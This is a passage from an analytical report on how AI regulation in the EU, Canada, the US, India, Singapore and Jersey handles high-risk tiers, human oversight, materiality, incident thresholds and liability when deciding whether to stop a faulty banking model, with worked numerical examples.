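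Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the tier. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but not if it scores the applicants. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparatory unless it also recommends an outcome for the case.

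The provider decides for itself whether its system meets one of these conditions, and must document the assessment. But a system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk tier. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour, such as their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring is profiling, so the bank's model stays high-risk.

Having an analyst review a model's output does not change the model's risk tier. The European Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III of the AI Act. The analyst's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. This seems right, because if adding a reviewer were enough to leave the tier, every provider would add one, and the Act's requirements for effective oversight would never apply to systems whose reviewers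 are reviewers in name only. Splitting the model into modules doesn't change the tier either when their joint output influences a decision about a person, because the draft assesses those modules together.

### What Article 14 requires

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the duties of the high-risk tier into a checklist. Before a system goes on the market, its provider must meet seven requirements: a process for managing risk, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records, instructions that let deployers interpret the output, human oversight (Article 14), and adequate accuracy and security.

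Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer to apply, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
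- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state.

These abilities cover both an override and full disengagement. Article 14 does not require a control for partial disengagement, though a bank could provide one as a way to "intervene". It also sets no numerical threshold at which an overseer must act. Suppose the bank's credit model wrongly refuses 4% of applicants in a normal month and 20% after a data supplier changes a format. If a trained overseer can see the change and has a working stop control, the system can satisfy Article 14 at both rates. Any obligation to use the control comes from outside Article 14, such as from the deployer's duty to suspend a system that presents a risk.

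Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance firm, points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on AI liability, that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. Bauer adds that regulators cannot easily observe this ability. They can check that a bank assigned and trained someone, but that is weak evidence that the person would recognise a wrong refusal. Bauer also reads the draft guidelines as keeping a system high-risk when the added person cannot overturn its output. The draft goes further. For a listed use, adding a reviewer does not by itself remove the high-risk status, even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output.

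The stage at which a human reviews the system's output also matters. In the recruitment process that Punzi and colleagues examined, software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision. If recruiters look only at the shortlist, the system is in automated operation for everyone else, because no person approves those rejections or has a chance to override them.

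The two-person check on remote biometric matches is stricter, because each person must confirm the match separately. If one checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, 100 out of 1,000 get past that checker. Only 10 get past both if a second checker makes independent mistakes at the same rate, but 50 do if the second checker sees the same blurred photograph and repeats half of the first one's mistakes. The protection therefore depends heavily on how independent the two checks are. A second checker also increases the number of genuine matches rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, the pair reject 9.75%, because either one can prevent confirmation. That is a reasonable trade for fewer false accusations when a match could lead to someone's removal from a building or a call to the police.

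### When the EU rules begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start date for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

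The regulation also narrowed the product route. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation moved machinery to the part of Annex I that covers aircraft and motor vehicles, where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

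The Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The European Union's amendment confirms that if one copy was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private bank could run an old credit model for much longer without meeting Article 14. This may discourage the bank from repairing a fault, because the repair could require a significant design change, which would make the full set of duties apply.

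Bauer argues that until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, only contracts might determine whether an AI supplier actually provides a human fallback. That is true of the Act's requirements, but data protection law already gives some protection to a borrower who is refused a loan.

### Three other designs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their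 point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency. It held that the agency's automated score was itself a decision where the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it.

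Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a questionnaire about a system and its effects, and the percentage of risk points sets the system's impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV anything higher. Effects range from brief and easily reversed at level I to irreversible at level IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable.

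Safeguards can lower a system's level in Canada. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for measures that reduce risk, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the system's score. A system that begins at 55% then falls from level III to level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Under the EU's draft, by contrast, a listed use stays in the high-risk tier however much supervision is added. Canada's method rewards preparation, but it lets consultation and documentation substitute for a human decision-maker.

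*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that executive policy sets much of the federal approach. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

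An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet these minimum practices, even if no harm has been measured. An agency that never tested its benefits system would have to stop using it even if the system happened to be accurate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if, for example, following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

| Design | What puts a use in the upper tier | What a person must do |
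|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed purpose, or a safety role in certain products | Be able to overrule and halt the system; confirm each biometric match in pairs |
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Decide, unless an exception applies; under a contract or consent, step in on request |
| Canada's directive | A questionnaire score above 50% | Make the final decision |
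| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | Oversee the system and intervene where suitable |

These rules would treat the bank's credit-scoring model differently. The AI Act would let it refuse applicants automatically if a capable person oversaw it. The GDPR would let a refused applicant demand human intervention. If a Canadian department used the same model for public loans and its impact score was 55% after any deduction, an official would have to make every final decision.

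### A score for when not to automate

Laws set minimum requirements, and an organisation can decide to keep a person involved even where the law would allow automation. In *When Not to Automate* (2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica propose a protocol for that decision. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but the protocol's settings are not the bank's official policy.

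The protocol assesses a job through five gates and stops at the first failure. The first gate requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four cover the loss of unwritten expertise, the loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and damage to trust. Each of these risks is scored from 0 to 1, and a job fails the gate at 0.70 or above. A job that fails on benefit, expertise or resilience stays with people. If it fails on trust, AI assists and a human decides. If it fails on regulatory exposure, it is classed as "hybrid", meaning that AI does the work and a human supervises. A job that passes every gate is still "hybrid" if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or above.

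Regulatory exposure is itself a weighted sum:

$$RE=0.4\,CQ+0.4\,JU+0.2\,RV$$

*CQ* measures the consequences for customers, with extra weight for credit decisions and sensitive data. *JU* covers the legal setting: how many bodies audit the work, whether the law already requires a human, and whether regulators have imposed sanctions before. It also includes a multiplier for the country. *RV* is the cost of bringing human oversight back, as a fraction of €500,000. In the paper's example, a British loan-approval job scores 1.00 on *CQ*, 0.91 on *JU* and 0.40 on *RV*, which gives it an exposure of about 0.85 and makes it a hybrid.

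The formula is partly circular, because one of its inputs is whether the law already requires a human. If British law did not require one for that job, and everything else stayed the same, *JU* would fall to about 0.51 and the total to 0.68, so the job would clear the regulatory gate. Moving the same job to Spain, whose multiplier is 1.2 instead of 1.1, would raise the total to 0.702 and make it a hybrid again. Whether a human supervises loans would then depend on a difference of 0.1 in a multiplier that the researchers chose by judgement.

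The gate can also miss a legal duty that it knows about. Take a Spanish recruitment job with sensitive data, three auditing bodies, past sanctions, a legal requirement for human oversight and the highest possible cost of reversal. It makes no credit decisions and does not affect customers directly, so *CQ* is only 0.11 and the total is

$$0.4\times0.11+0.4\times1+0.2\times1\approx0.64.$$

The job clears the regulatory gate even though the law requires a human. The check on the average might still catch it, depending on the other scores, but low scores elsewhere should not outweigh a binding legal duty. A bank could fix this by checking the law first and using the score only where the law leaves a choice.

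Little evidence supports the figure of 0.70. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues link it to the point at which automation would conflict with current or imminent rules in at least one of five pilot jurisdictions, but they report no data placing that point at 0.70. The lab's own experts chose all the settings by agreement. An ongoing study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions has no results yet. The researchers tested four jobs and found that the threshold could rise by at least 14% in each case without changing the outcome. However, this stability doesn't show that the outcomes are correct, and none of them depends on the regulatory gate.

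The protocol can also project scores forward. By default, regulatory exposure rises by 0.05 a year, so a job at 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years and need a new assessment. Regulation does not always tighten on that schedule. The EU has just delayed its rules for listed uses by sixteen months, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that the United States revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

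The paper's check on whole processes is perhaps its most useful part. Each of the five steps in a loan application might be safe to automate on its own, but automating them all would leave no person involved. The protocol warns when automated steps account for at least 80% of the process's time, unless a legally required human remains at some step. That exception is generous because the remaining human may see only one of the five steps and may be unable to do the other four.

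### From high risk to human control

"High risk, so a human must be in control" sounds almost self-evident, but it depends on several claims:

1. Errors in this use can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.
2. The system will make some errors that testing before launch did not reveal.
3. A person in control will prevent more harm than that person causes.
4. No other safeguard would prevent as much harm at a lower cost.
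5. Therefore the law should require human control over every such system.

A risk tier is evidence only that serious harm is possible, not that the other conditions on the list are met. It is safe to assume that most systems will make unforeseen errors. Whether a person prevents more harm than they cause is an empirical question, and the answer is different for a radiologist who has ten minutes per scan than for a clerk who has ten seconds per form. Other safeguards, such as a limit on loan size, a second model or a fast appeal, may work better than a person.

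The evidence needed to justify human control depends on what "control" means. A power to override is justified if the overseer sometimes knows better than the system, as when they learn that a data supplier has changed its format. A rule that a human must make every final decision is justified only if the human's changes do more good than harm across all cases. Article 14 therefore rests on a weaker and more plausible claim than levels III and IV of Canada's directive.

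A person refused a loan may also be owed a hearing from someone who can consider their reasons, change the decision and answer for it, even if the reviewer makes no fewer mistakes than the model. This is a fairly good argument for the GDPR's right to human intervention, but a much weaker one for having a human check every approval, because few people want to contest a loan they have received.

### A system that outperforms its staff

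Suppose the bank's credit model gets 4% of 10,000 applications wrong, and staff working alone would get 8% wrong. The bank requires an analyst to confirm or change every decision. The analysts correct half of the model's 400 errors, but also reverse 3% of its 9,600 correct decisions. This leaves 200 of the original errors and adds 288 new ones, for a total of 488, which is fewer than the 800 staff would make alone but more than the model's 400.

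In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *b* of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only when

$$c\,e>b\,(1-e).$$

With *c* at one half and *e* at 4%, reviewers must spoil fewer than about 2.1% of correct decisions. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to about 0.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

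The errors may not be equally harmful, though. Review still reduces harm if the 200 errors that analysts correct are on average more than 1.44 times as harmful as the 288 they introduce. This might be the case if the errors they correct are mostly ruinous loans and the errors they introduce are mostly refusals of small ones. The bank would have to measure the harm, because the model's place in the high-risk tier does not show whether review reduces it.

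The AI Act makes no exception for a system that outperforms people. Under Article 6(3), a listed system's classification depends on the task it performs, and the European Commission's draft rules out separately assessing whether the system is actually risky. A model that halves wrongful refusals therefore stays in the same tier as one that doubles them. This causes limited harm under Article 14, which allows the overseer to leave good decisions alone. Under a rule like Canada's, which requires a human to make the final decision, the better model would lose some of its advantage unless officials learned to intervene rarely, and then their decision would be largely a formality. The US waiver addresses the problem most directly because it lets an agency drop a practice that would increase overall risk, but it also lets an official remove a safeguard based on a mistaken prediction.

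### A low tier at enormous scale

A fault in the bank's fraud model makes it wrongly block 12,000 payments a day, or 500 an hour, while the credit model makes 400 errors in its entire batch of 10,000 applications. Only the credit model is high-risk, because there is an exception for fraud detection. Under the European Commission's draft, that exception holds even if the fraud model's output later feeds into someone's credit score.

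The same Commission draft counts payment services among the essential private services, but the listed high-risk use is evaluating people's creditworthiness, which a model that blocks their cards does not do. Life and health insurance have no equivalent exception for fraud detection, so a system that assesses applicants' risk stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detector is a distinct system.

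High volume does not bring one deployer's system under Annex III. Under Article 7, the Commission considers how widely such systems operate and how many people they could harm when it decides whether to add a new use to the list, but that judgement covers a whole category. Volume does not matter under Article 22 of the GDPR either, because the test is how a decision affects the individual. A blocked coffee purchase probably has no similarly significant effect on anyone, even if 12,000 purchases are blocked. The pensioner left without medicine has a stronger claim under Article 22.

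Moving the fraud model into a tier that requires human decisions would not work either. Reviewing 2 million payments a day at one minute each would take about 33,000 hours, which would require more than 4,000 analysts on eight-hour shifts. When a system can cause a very large number of small harms, the limit should be on the total, such as the number of honest customers a model may block in a day before the bank has to restrict it.

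## Materiality measured in transactions, people and liability

A bank that wants to limit the total harm a model can do must first decide what to count. It could count payments, customers, dollars or lawsuits, and each would produce a different list of its most important systems. These are all measures of *materiality*, which is how much depends on a system. Materiality differs from risk, which is how likely the system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do.

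The bank's fraud model is highly material because it screens 2 million payments a day, even in a year when it works perfectly. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a third of the bank's branches fails constantly, but it is much less material because very little depends on it. If the bank buys a competitor and doubles its payments overnight, the fraud model becomes more material even if it stays just as accurate. A fault in the model can raise the risk within an hour without changing its materiality, because the same number of payments still depends on it.

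High materiality is not in itself a reason to stop a system. In the cost comparison, the volume of decisions multiplies the fallback's errors as well as the AI's, and only the cost of switching stays fixed. With a switching cost of $300,000, a full stop during a one-day fault broke even at a wrong-block rate of 2.3%. If payments and attempted fraud both double, the rate becomes

$$\frac{\$780{,}000+\$300{,}000}{\$60{,}000{,}000}=1.8\%.$$

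The figure never falls below 1.3%, the break-even rate when switching is free, however large the bank grows. If the fallback is a team of analysts, growth can even make a stop harder to justify, because the team can't keep up.

Materiality is a better guide to how a bank should prepare. The fault costs the bank $150,000 a day because more payments are wrongly blocked. The same fault would cost a bank with one hundredth of the payments $1,500 a day. The smaller bank probably only needs to check its error rate once a week, while the larger one needs to check daily and have its fallback ready to run.

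### What each measure misses

The share of transactions that pass through a system is the easiest measure to collect. The fraud model handles every card payment, so it ranks far above the credit model and its 10,000 applications. But this measure counts a coffee purchase and a mortgage equally. Weighting transactions by value corrects this, but then a $12 prescription counts for almost nothing next to a company's $2 million transfer. Value is also a poor proxy for loss, since a bank that delays that transfer by an hour usually doesn't cause a $2 million loss.

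A count of the people affected gives the pensioner at the pharmacy the same weight as a teenager who couldn't buy a video game, since each is one of 12,000 customers. The count also depends on whether the bank includes people affected indirectly. If the model blocks a small firm's payroll, forty employees may go unpaid, but a count of clients would include only the firm.

The bank could give more weight to vulnerable people, but it rarely knows who they are, and asking customers about their health or savings would be intrusive. It could use the type of payment instead, because a blocked payment to a pharmacy, landlord or electricity company is more likely to hurt someone than one to a cinema. This would still miss a diabetic customer whose card fails at a petrol station on the way to hospital.

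The cost comparison uses financial loss because it puts different kinds of harm on one scale. But financial loss leaves out harms that nobody has priced, and it is often known late, because fraud victims may not notice a theft until they read their statements. The measure also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Legal liability includes only harm that somebody can make the bank pay for, so it mostly misses small harms such as a declined coffee purchase, which hardly anyone sues over.

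*Reliance* is how closely decisions follow a system's outputs. A bank might measure it by how often analysts change what the credit model recommends. But if they change only 1%, either the model is very good or the analysts aren't checking. The bank can find out which by including some applications with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the analysts catch.

A fault that lasts twice as long affects twice as many payments, but the harm to one person can grow much faster than that. Someone may barely notice a benefit that arrives a day late, but may have missed the rent after a month without it.

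Replaceability is how quickly and how well something else could do the work. The bank can replace its fraud model with fixed rules, but not with manual review, which would take 4,000 or more analysts. Replaceability measures the harm of stopping the system, while most of the other measures cover the harm its errors could do if it keeps running. A bank that combines all the measures into one score will know that a system matters, but not whether it needs closer monitoring or a better fallback.

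### How financial regulators rate materiality

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), released as a draft in June, tells banks and other financial firms to sort all their models into risk tiers, with materiality and complexity among the inputs. Materiality covers a model's significance to the business, its effect on financial and operational results, and its possible consequences for consumers. Complexity covers how hard the model is to understand and oversee, so it is a partial proxy for the chance that something goes wrong unnoticed.

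The central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). EconoTimes reports that tiers still depend on materiality and complexity, and that people must be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI systems. The article does not mention the draft's three points on dilution, autonomy and kill switches, so these are confirmed only for the June draft.

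The draft forbids letting one factor offset or dilute another. Suppose a bank scores its fraud model 5 out of 5 for materiality and 2 for complexity, and puts any model that averages 4 or more in the top tier. The average is 3.5, so a model that screens every payment ends up in the middle tier because it is simple. Santander's protocol has the same weakness because it uses a weighted average of risk scores. A bank could comply by letting materiality set a model's minimum tier and letting complexity only raise it. The draft may also allow low complexity to lower the tier slightly, because its example of unacceptable offsetting is a "disproportionate reduction" in the tier of a highly material model.

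For AI, India's draft adds reliance and autonomy to the factors that determine a model's tier. A credit model that refuses applicants by itself would tend to be in a higher tier than the same model advising an analyst. The European Commission's draft guidelines take the opposite position. India's approach reflects the danger more accurately if the analyst really decides. Its draft also directs firms to consider automation bias, over-reliance and decision fatigue, which partly guards against analysts who approve everything.

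A model's tier affects how thoroughly the firm validates it, who approves it, how closely staff monitor it and what continuity plans it needs. The board's risk committee must approve models in the top tier. The draft also calls for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements", but does not state when to use them. The closest it comes to a criterion is a general rule that a firm should act promptly when a model's risk exceeds the firm's *risk appetite*, the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept. Possible actions range from extra controls and restrictions on use to decommissioning. A bank could turn this rule into a threshold, such as a board limit of 1% wrong blocks, but the draft leaves the number to the bank.

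One much stricter sentence in the draft bars firms from using any model that harms a consumer. Taken literally, this would rule out the fraud model, which blocks honest customers even when it works well. It would also rule out the fixed rules that might replace the model, because the draft's definition of a model includes decision-based rules. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here too, and a sensible supervisor would presumably read the sentence as a ban on unjustified harm.

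Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that each institution is to meet them in a way that suits the nature and scale of its AI use. The consultation draft of November 2025 had firms rate each use by impact, complexity and reliance, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Impact and reliance together come close to materiality, while complexity, as in India, has more to do with how likely the firm is to miss a fault.

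Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk-management systems, and October 2028 for controls over an AI system's life cycle. A Singapore bank might therefore rate its fraud model as highly material a year before the matching controls are due.

The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (July 2026) is more concrete, although it creates no new requirements. It calls a use of AI material if failure, misuse or poor performance could significantly affect customers, regulated activity, regulatory reporting, financial crime controls or the firm's risk profile. It also provides a three-level scale covering eight factors: customer impact, regulatory reporting, financial crime, data sensitivity, autonomy, complexity, reversibility and reliance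 on third parties.

Fraud detection is at the top level of Jersey's ladder, but the EU's AI Act leaves it out of the high-risk tier. They differ because the EU's list of credit uses protects the person a system evaluates, while Jersey's regulator also cares whether a firm's defences against crime keep working. A fraud model therefore matters in Jersey even if it never treats a customer unfairly.

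Jersey's materiality scale mixes materiality with risk because it takes into account a model's opacity, which makes the model harder to check but no more important to the firm. This does little harm when a firm uses the scale to decide how much governance a system needs, but it would cause trouble if the firm treated a system's level as a reason to stop the system. The guidance recommends an explicit fallback or manual override for the top level, and its scenarios give reasons for using them. When an outside AI service for checking new customers goes down, a firm may pause or limit onboarding, or review documents by hand. When a fraud model's accuracy declines, the firm may increase human review or return to fixed rules. The Jersey Financial Services Commission suggests setting thresholds for review or escalation but gives no figures.

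The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has proposed a menu of twelve sound practices for adopting AI and took comments until 22 July 2026. The practices would not be binding, and firms could apply them in proportion to their circumstances. One of the consultation questions is whether the practices deal adequately with newer forms of AI such as agents.

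### The EU's thresholds for reporting an incident

Unlike these schemes, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms handle IT failures, gives banks numerical thresholds, though for a different purpose. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772 sets out when a firm must classify an incident as "major" and report it to its supervisor.

| Criterion | Threshold |
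|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the affected service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in the service; more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions, by number or value; or any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Duration and downtime | An incident of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function |
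| Economic impact | Actual or likely costs and losses above €100,000 |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the firm's objectives or its compliance |

An incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses the thresholds for at least two of the six criteria or involves malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data losses. Clients and transactions belong to the same criterion, so an incident that affects 20% of a bank's clients and 20% of its payments meets only one criterion. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and jointly meet the test.

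Suppose a failed software update caused the fraud model's fault. The cause matters because DORA covers events that compromise the security of a firm's network and information systems, and a model that merely misjudges holiday spending might not qualify. The fault adds 10,000 wrong blocks a day at $15 each, so if we count a dollar as a euro for simplicity, it costs more than €100,000 within the first day. On the second day the incident also passes 24 hours, and the bank then has a major incident to report.

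The bank reaches the scale thresholds much later. If every wrong block affects a different client, the number of clients exceeds 100,000 on the eleventh day. The number of payments exceeds 10% of the daily average only on the twenty-first day, even if the bank counts every payment blocked since the fault began. An error that costs little each time can therefore stay below the transaction threshold for weeks in a very large service.

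Under DORA, a bank must send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it, with fuller reports afterwards. DORA separately requires plans for containing incidents, but meeting the thresholds for a major incident does not in itself oblige the bank to switch off a system.

### Using a reporting threshold to stop a system

There is a reasonable case for borrowing the DORA numbers. European banks already collect the data, and a supervisor can check afterwards whether losses passed €100,000 far more easily than it can check a cost comparison based on many assumptions. A fixed number also makes it harder for a bank to put off a stop for a week because it expects a fix by evening each day. Requiring two criteria makes it less likely that one noisy measurement will stop a sound system. Numbers that trigger a stop are not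 unusual, since exchanges use price limits and the US AI Kill Switch bill contains thresholds for death and damage.

The fraud model's fault becomes reportable by the second day, when a full stop would still cost $210,000 a day more than continuing. The incident rules cover only what has gone wrong, not the fallback. That is fine for a report, because an unnecessary one wastes only some staff time. Halting a healthy fraud model costs the bank $360,000 a day, so a stop should require much stronger evidence.

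The downtime and loss thresholds are also better suited to deciding when to report an incident than when to stop a system. Downtime is counted only once a service is off, so a bank that halts its card payments because of a fault may exceed the two-hour limit by doing so. This gives a bank that wants to avoid filing a major-incident report a small reason to leave a faulty system running. The €100,000 threshold is the same for every firm, although a loss of that size could ruin a small lender and is less than the large bank would lose in one day of the fault.

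Numerical measures of materiality miss some harms. A lender that wrongly refuses loans to 40 people because of their nationality has affected few clients and may have lost little money. Considering reputational damage might reveal the problem if the applicants complain, but many refused applicants don't know why they were refused.

A better use of the thresholds is to force a decision. When an incident becomes reportable, a firm could require a named person to compare continued operation with each available fallback and record the choice before sending the initial notice. At the bank, this would favor partial disengagement over a full stop. Where the fallback is nearly harmless, such as delaying a non-urgent decision by a day, a firm could sensibly have the reporting threshold trigger an automatic stop as well.

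### Liability that makes a firm stop too late or too early

Liability makes a firm pay for part of the harm its AI system causes, and so affects when the firm will want to stop using it. Liability distorts that decision when the firm pays for a different share of the AI's harm than of the fallback's harm.

In the cost comparison, a wrong block cost the bank $15, and a full stop broke even at a wrong-block rate of 1.3%. Suppose each wrong block also costs the customer $40, in late fees or a wasted journey, which the bank never pays. Counting everyone's losses, a full stop is better when

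$$2{,}000{,}000\times r\times\$55+\$100{,}000>6{,}000\times\$55+\$400{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r>0.57\%.$$

The faulty model's rate is 0.6%. A bank that could not separate foreign payments would keep the model running, although stopping it completely would be slightly better for the bank and its customers combined.

Suppose instead that $15 is the whole harm, and a new law fines the bank $60 for each wrong block by an AI system but nothing for a wrong block by fixed rules. The bank's own break-even rate drops to 0.26%. At a rate of 0.3%, the bank would switch to the rules, which wrongly block the same number of payments and miss four times as much fraud. A law that penalises only AI errors can therefore make customers worse off.

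Contracts can create similar distortions between provider and deployer. India's draft keeps a firm accountable for the outcomes of models it buys, and CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports the same principle in Singapore. A bank is therefore accountable for a model that its provider understands better. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, say $1 million, the provider pays nothing for losses beyond that amount. If the provider also owes compensation for downtime but not for wrong decisions, it has a financial reason to keep a faulty model online.

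The bank, too, has a reason to wait if it promised the provider a minimum number of payments and must pay for them while the model is off. India's draft lists documentation, audit rights, and continuity and exit arrangements among the terms a contract should include. The Jersey Financial Services Commission suggests agreed service levels and notice of incidents. A bank should probably also negotiate the right to suspend a model without penalty, and require the provider to warn it when the same model fails at another bank.

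Insurance changes a bank's incentive to stop a faulty system as losses grow. If the bank pays the first $1 million of losses and the insurer pays the next $10 million, a fault that loses $150,000 a day uses up the bank's share in about a week. For the next two months, each further day of the fault costs the bank nothing directly. Insurers usually try to prevent the bank from letting losses continue, for example by requiring it to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. But such a requirement can make the bank too quick to stop the system, because once its staff know of the fault, stopping protects the insurance claim even if the fallback causes losses that the policy doesn't cover.

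Product liability matters most where AI can injure people. The EU's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people normally have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could use it but a customer whose card was declined could not.

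The directive gives a provider reasons both to act quickly and to wait. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by its software updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. But a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, so a cautious lawyer may advise waiting for better evidence, even though the directive's preamble states that a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. US federal courts address this fear more directly by generally not allowing a claimant to use a later safety fix as proof of an earlier defect, partly so that companies don't delay repairs.

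Estimated liability may be low only because the people a system harms are unlikely to sue. Firms should estimate the harm first and the liability separately, so that whoever decides whether to stop the system can see when one is high and the other is low.

### Five million overcharges and 400 refusals

Suppose the bank uses another AI model to set the fee for converting currencies on foreign card payments. A fault adds 20 cents to each of 200,000 payments a day, and nobody notices for 25 days. The bank makes 5 million errors and overcharges customers by $1 million in total. Over the same period, a public agency's model wrongly refuses 400 people a benefit of $1,250 a month. Each wins an appeal after two months, by which time the agency has withheld $2,500 from each person, also $1 million in total.

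| | Overcharged payments | Refused benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,000,000 | 400 |
| People affected | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| Total amount | $1 million | $1 million |
| Amount per person | $1 | $2,500 |
| Repair | Automatic refund to the card | Back payment after an appeal; debts or eviction may remain |

The bank's fault is 12,500 times as large as the other when measured by transactions and 2,500 times as large when measured by people affected, but the two are equal in total amount. None of these figures reflects how much a lost dollar matters to the person who loses it.

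A standard assumption in economics is that losing a given percentage of one's income hurts equally at any level of income. The harm to one person in one month is then the natural logarithm of normal income divided by what is left. If each of the bank's customers has $3,000 a month and loses $1 once, the total is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\ln\frac{3{,}000}{2{,}999}\approx 333.$$

If each claimant normally has $1,500 a month, including the benefit, and lives on $250 for two months, the total is

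$$400\times 2\times\ln\frac{1{,}500}{250}\approx 1{,}433.$$

On this measure, the refusals do about 4.3 times as much harm as the overcharges. The result depends on the incomes and whether claimants have savings. If savings or relatives replace half of the missing benefit, the harm falls to about 431, still more than the overcharges cause. The calculation also leaves out any claimant who loses a home, so it probably understates the difference.

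Even so, the bank might be right to stop its model sooner than the agency does. It can reload last month's fee table in minutes, at almost no cost, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify stopping the model completely. The agency would harm eligible people if it halted every decision, so it can let the model keep granting benefits and have officials decide every case the model would refuse. Suppose the model refused 2,000 people in all. If an official takes one hour to review each case, at $50 an hour, the review costs $100,000. Even if officials find only half of the wrongful refusals, they restore $500,000 to 200 people on time.

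The triggers should differ as well. The bank's overcharges would quickly reach a limit of 100,000 affected clients, but the agency's wrongful refusals never would. For the bank, a limit on the total amount overcharged works well, because the errors are small, similar and easy to refund. The agency needs a limit on the number of confirmed wrongful refusals, perhaps as few as ten, whatever share of its decisions they represent.

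## Warning signals and where to set the threshold

An organisation can't apply a limit of ten confirmed wrongful refusals until somebody has confirmed them. The agency's 400 claimants needed two months to win their appeals, and a bank may need a year to find out that it made a bad loan. To act sooner, an organisation has to use signals that appear earlier but are less closely linked to harm. The table lists ten such signals, roughly from earliest to latest. The order is a judgement and will vary between systems.

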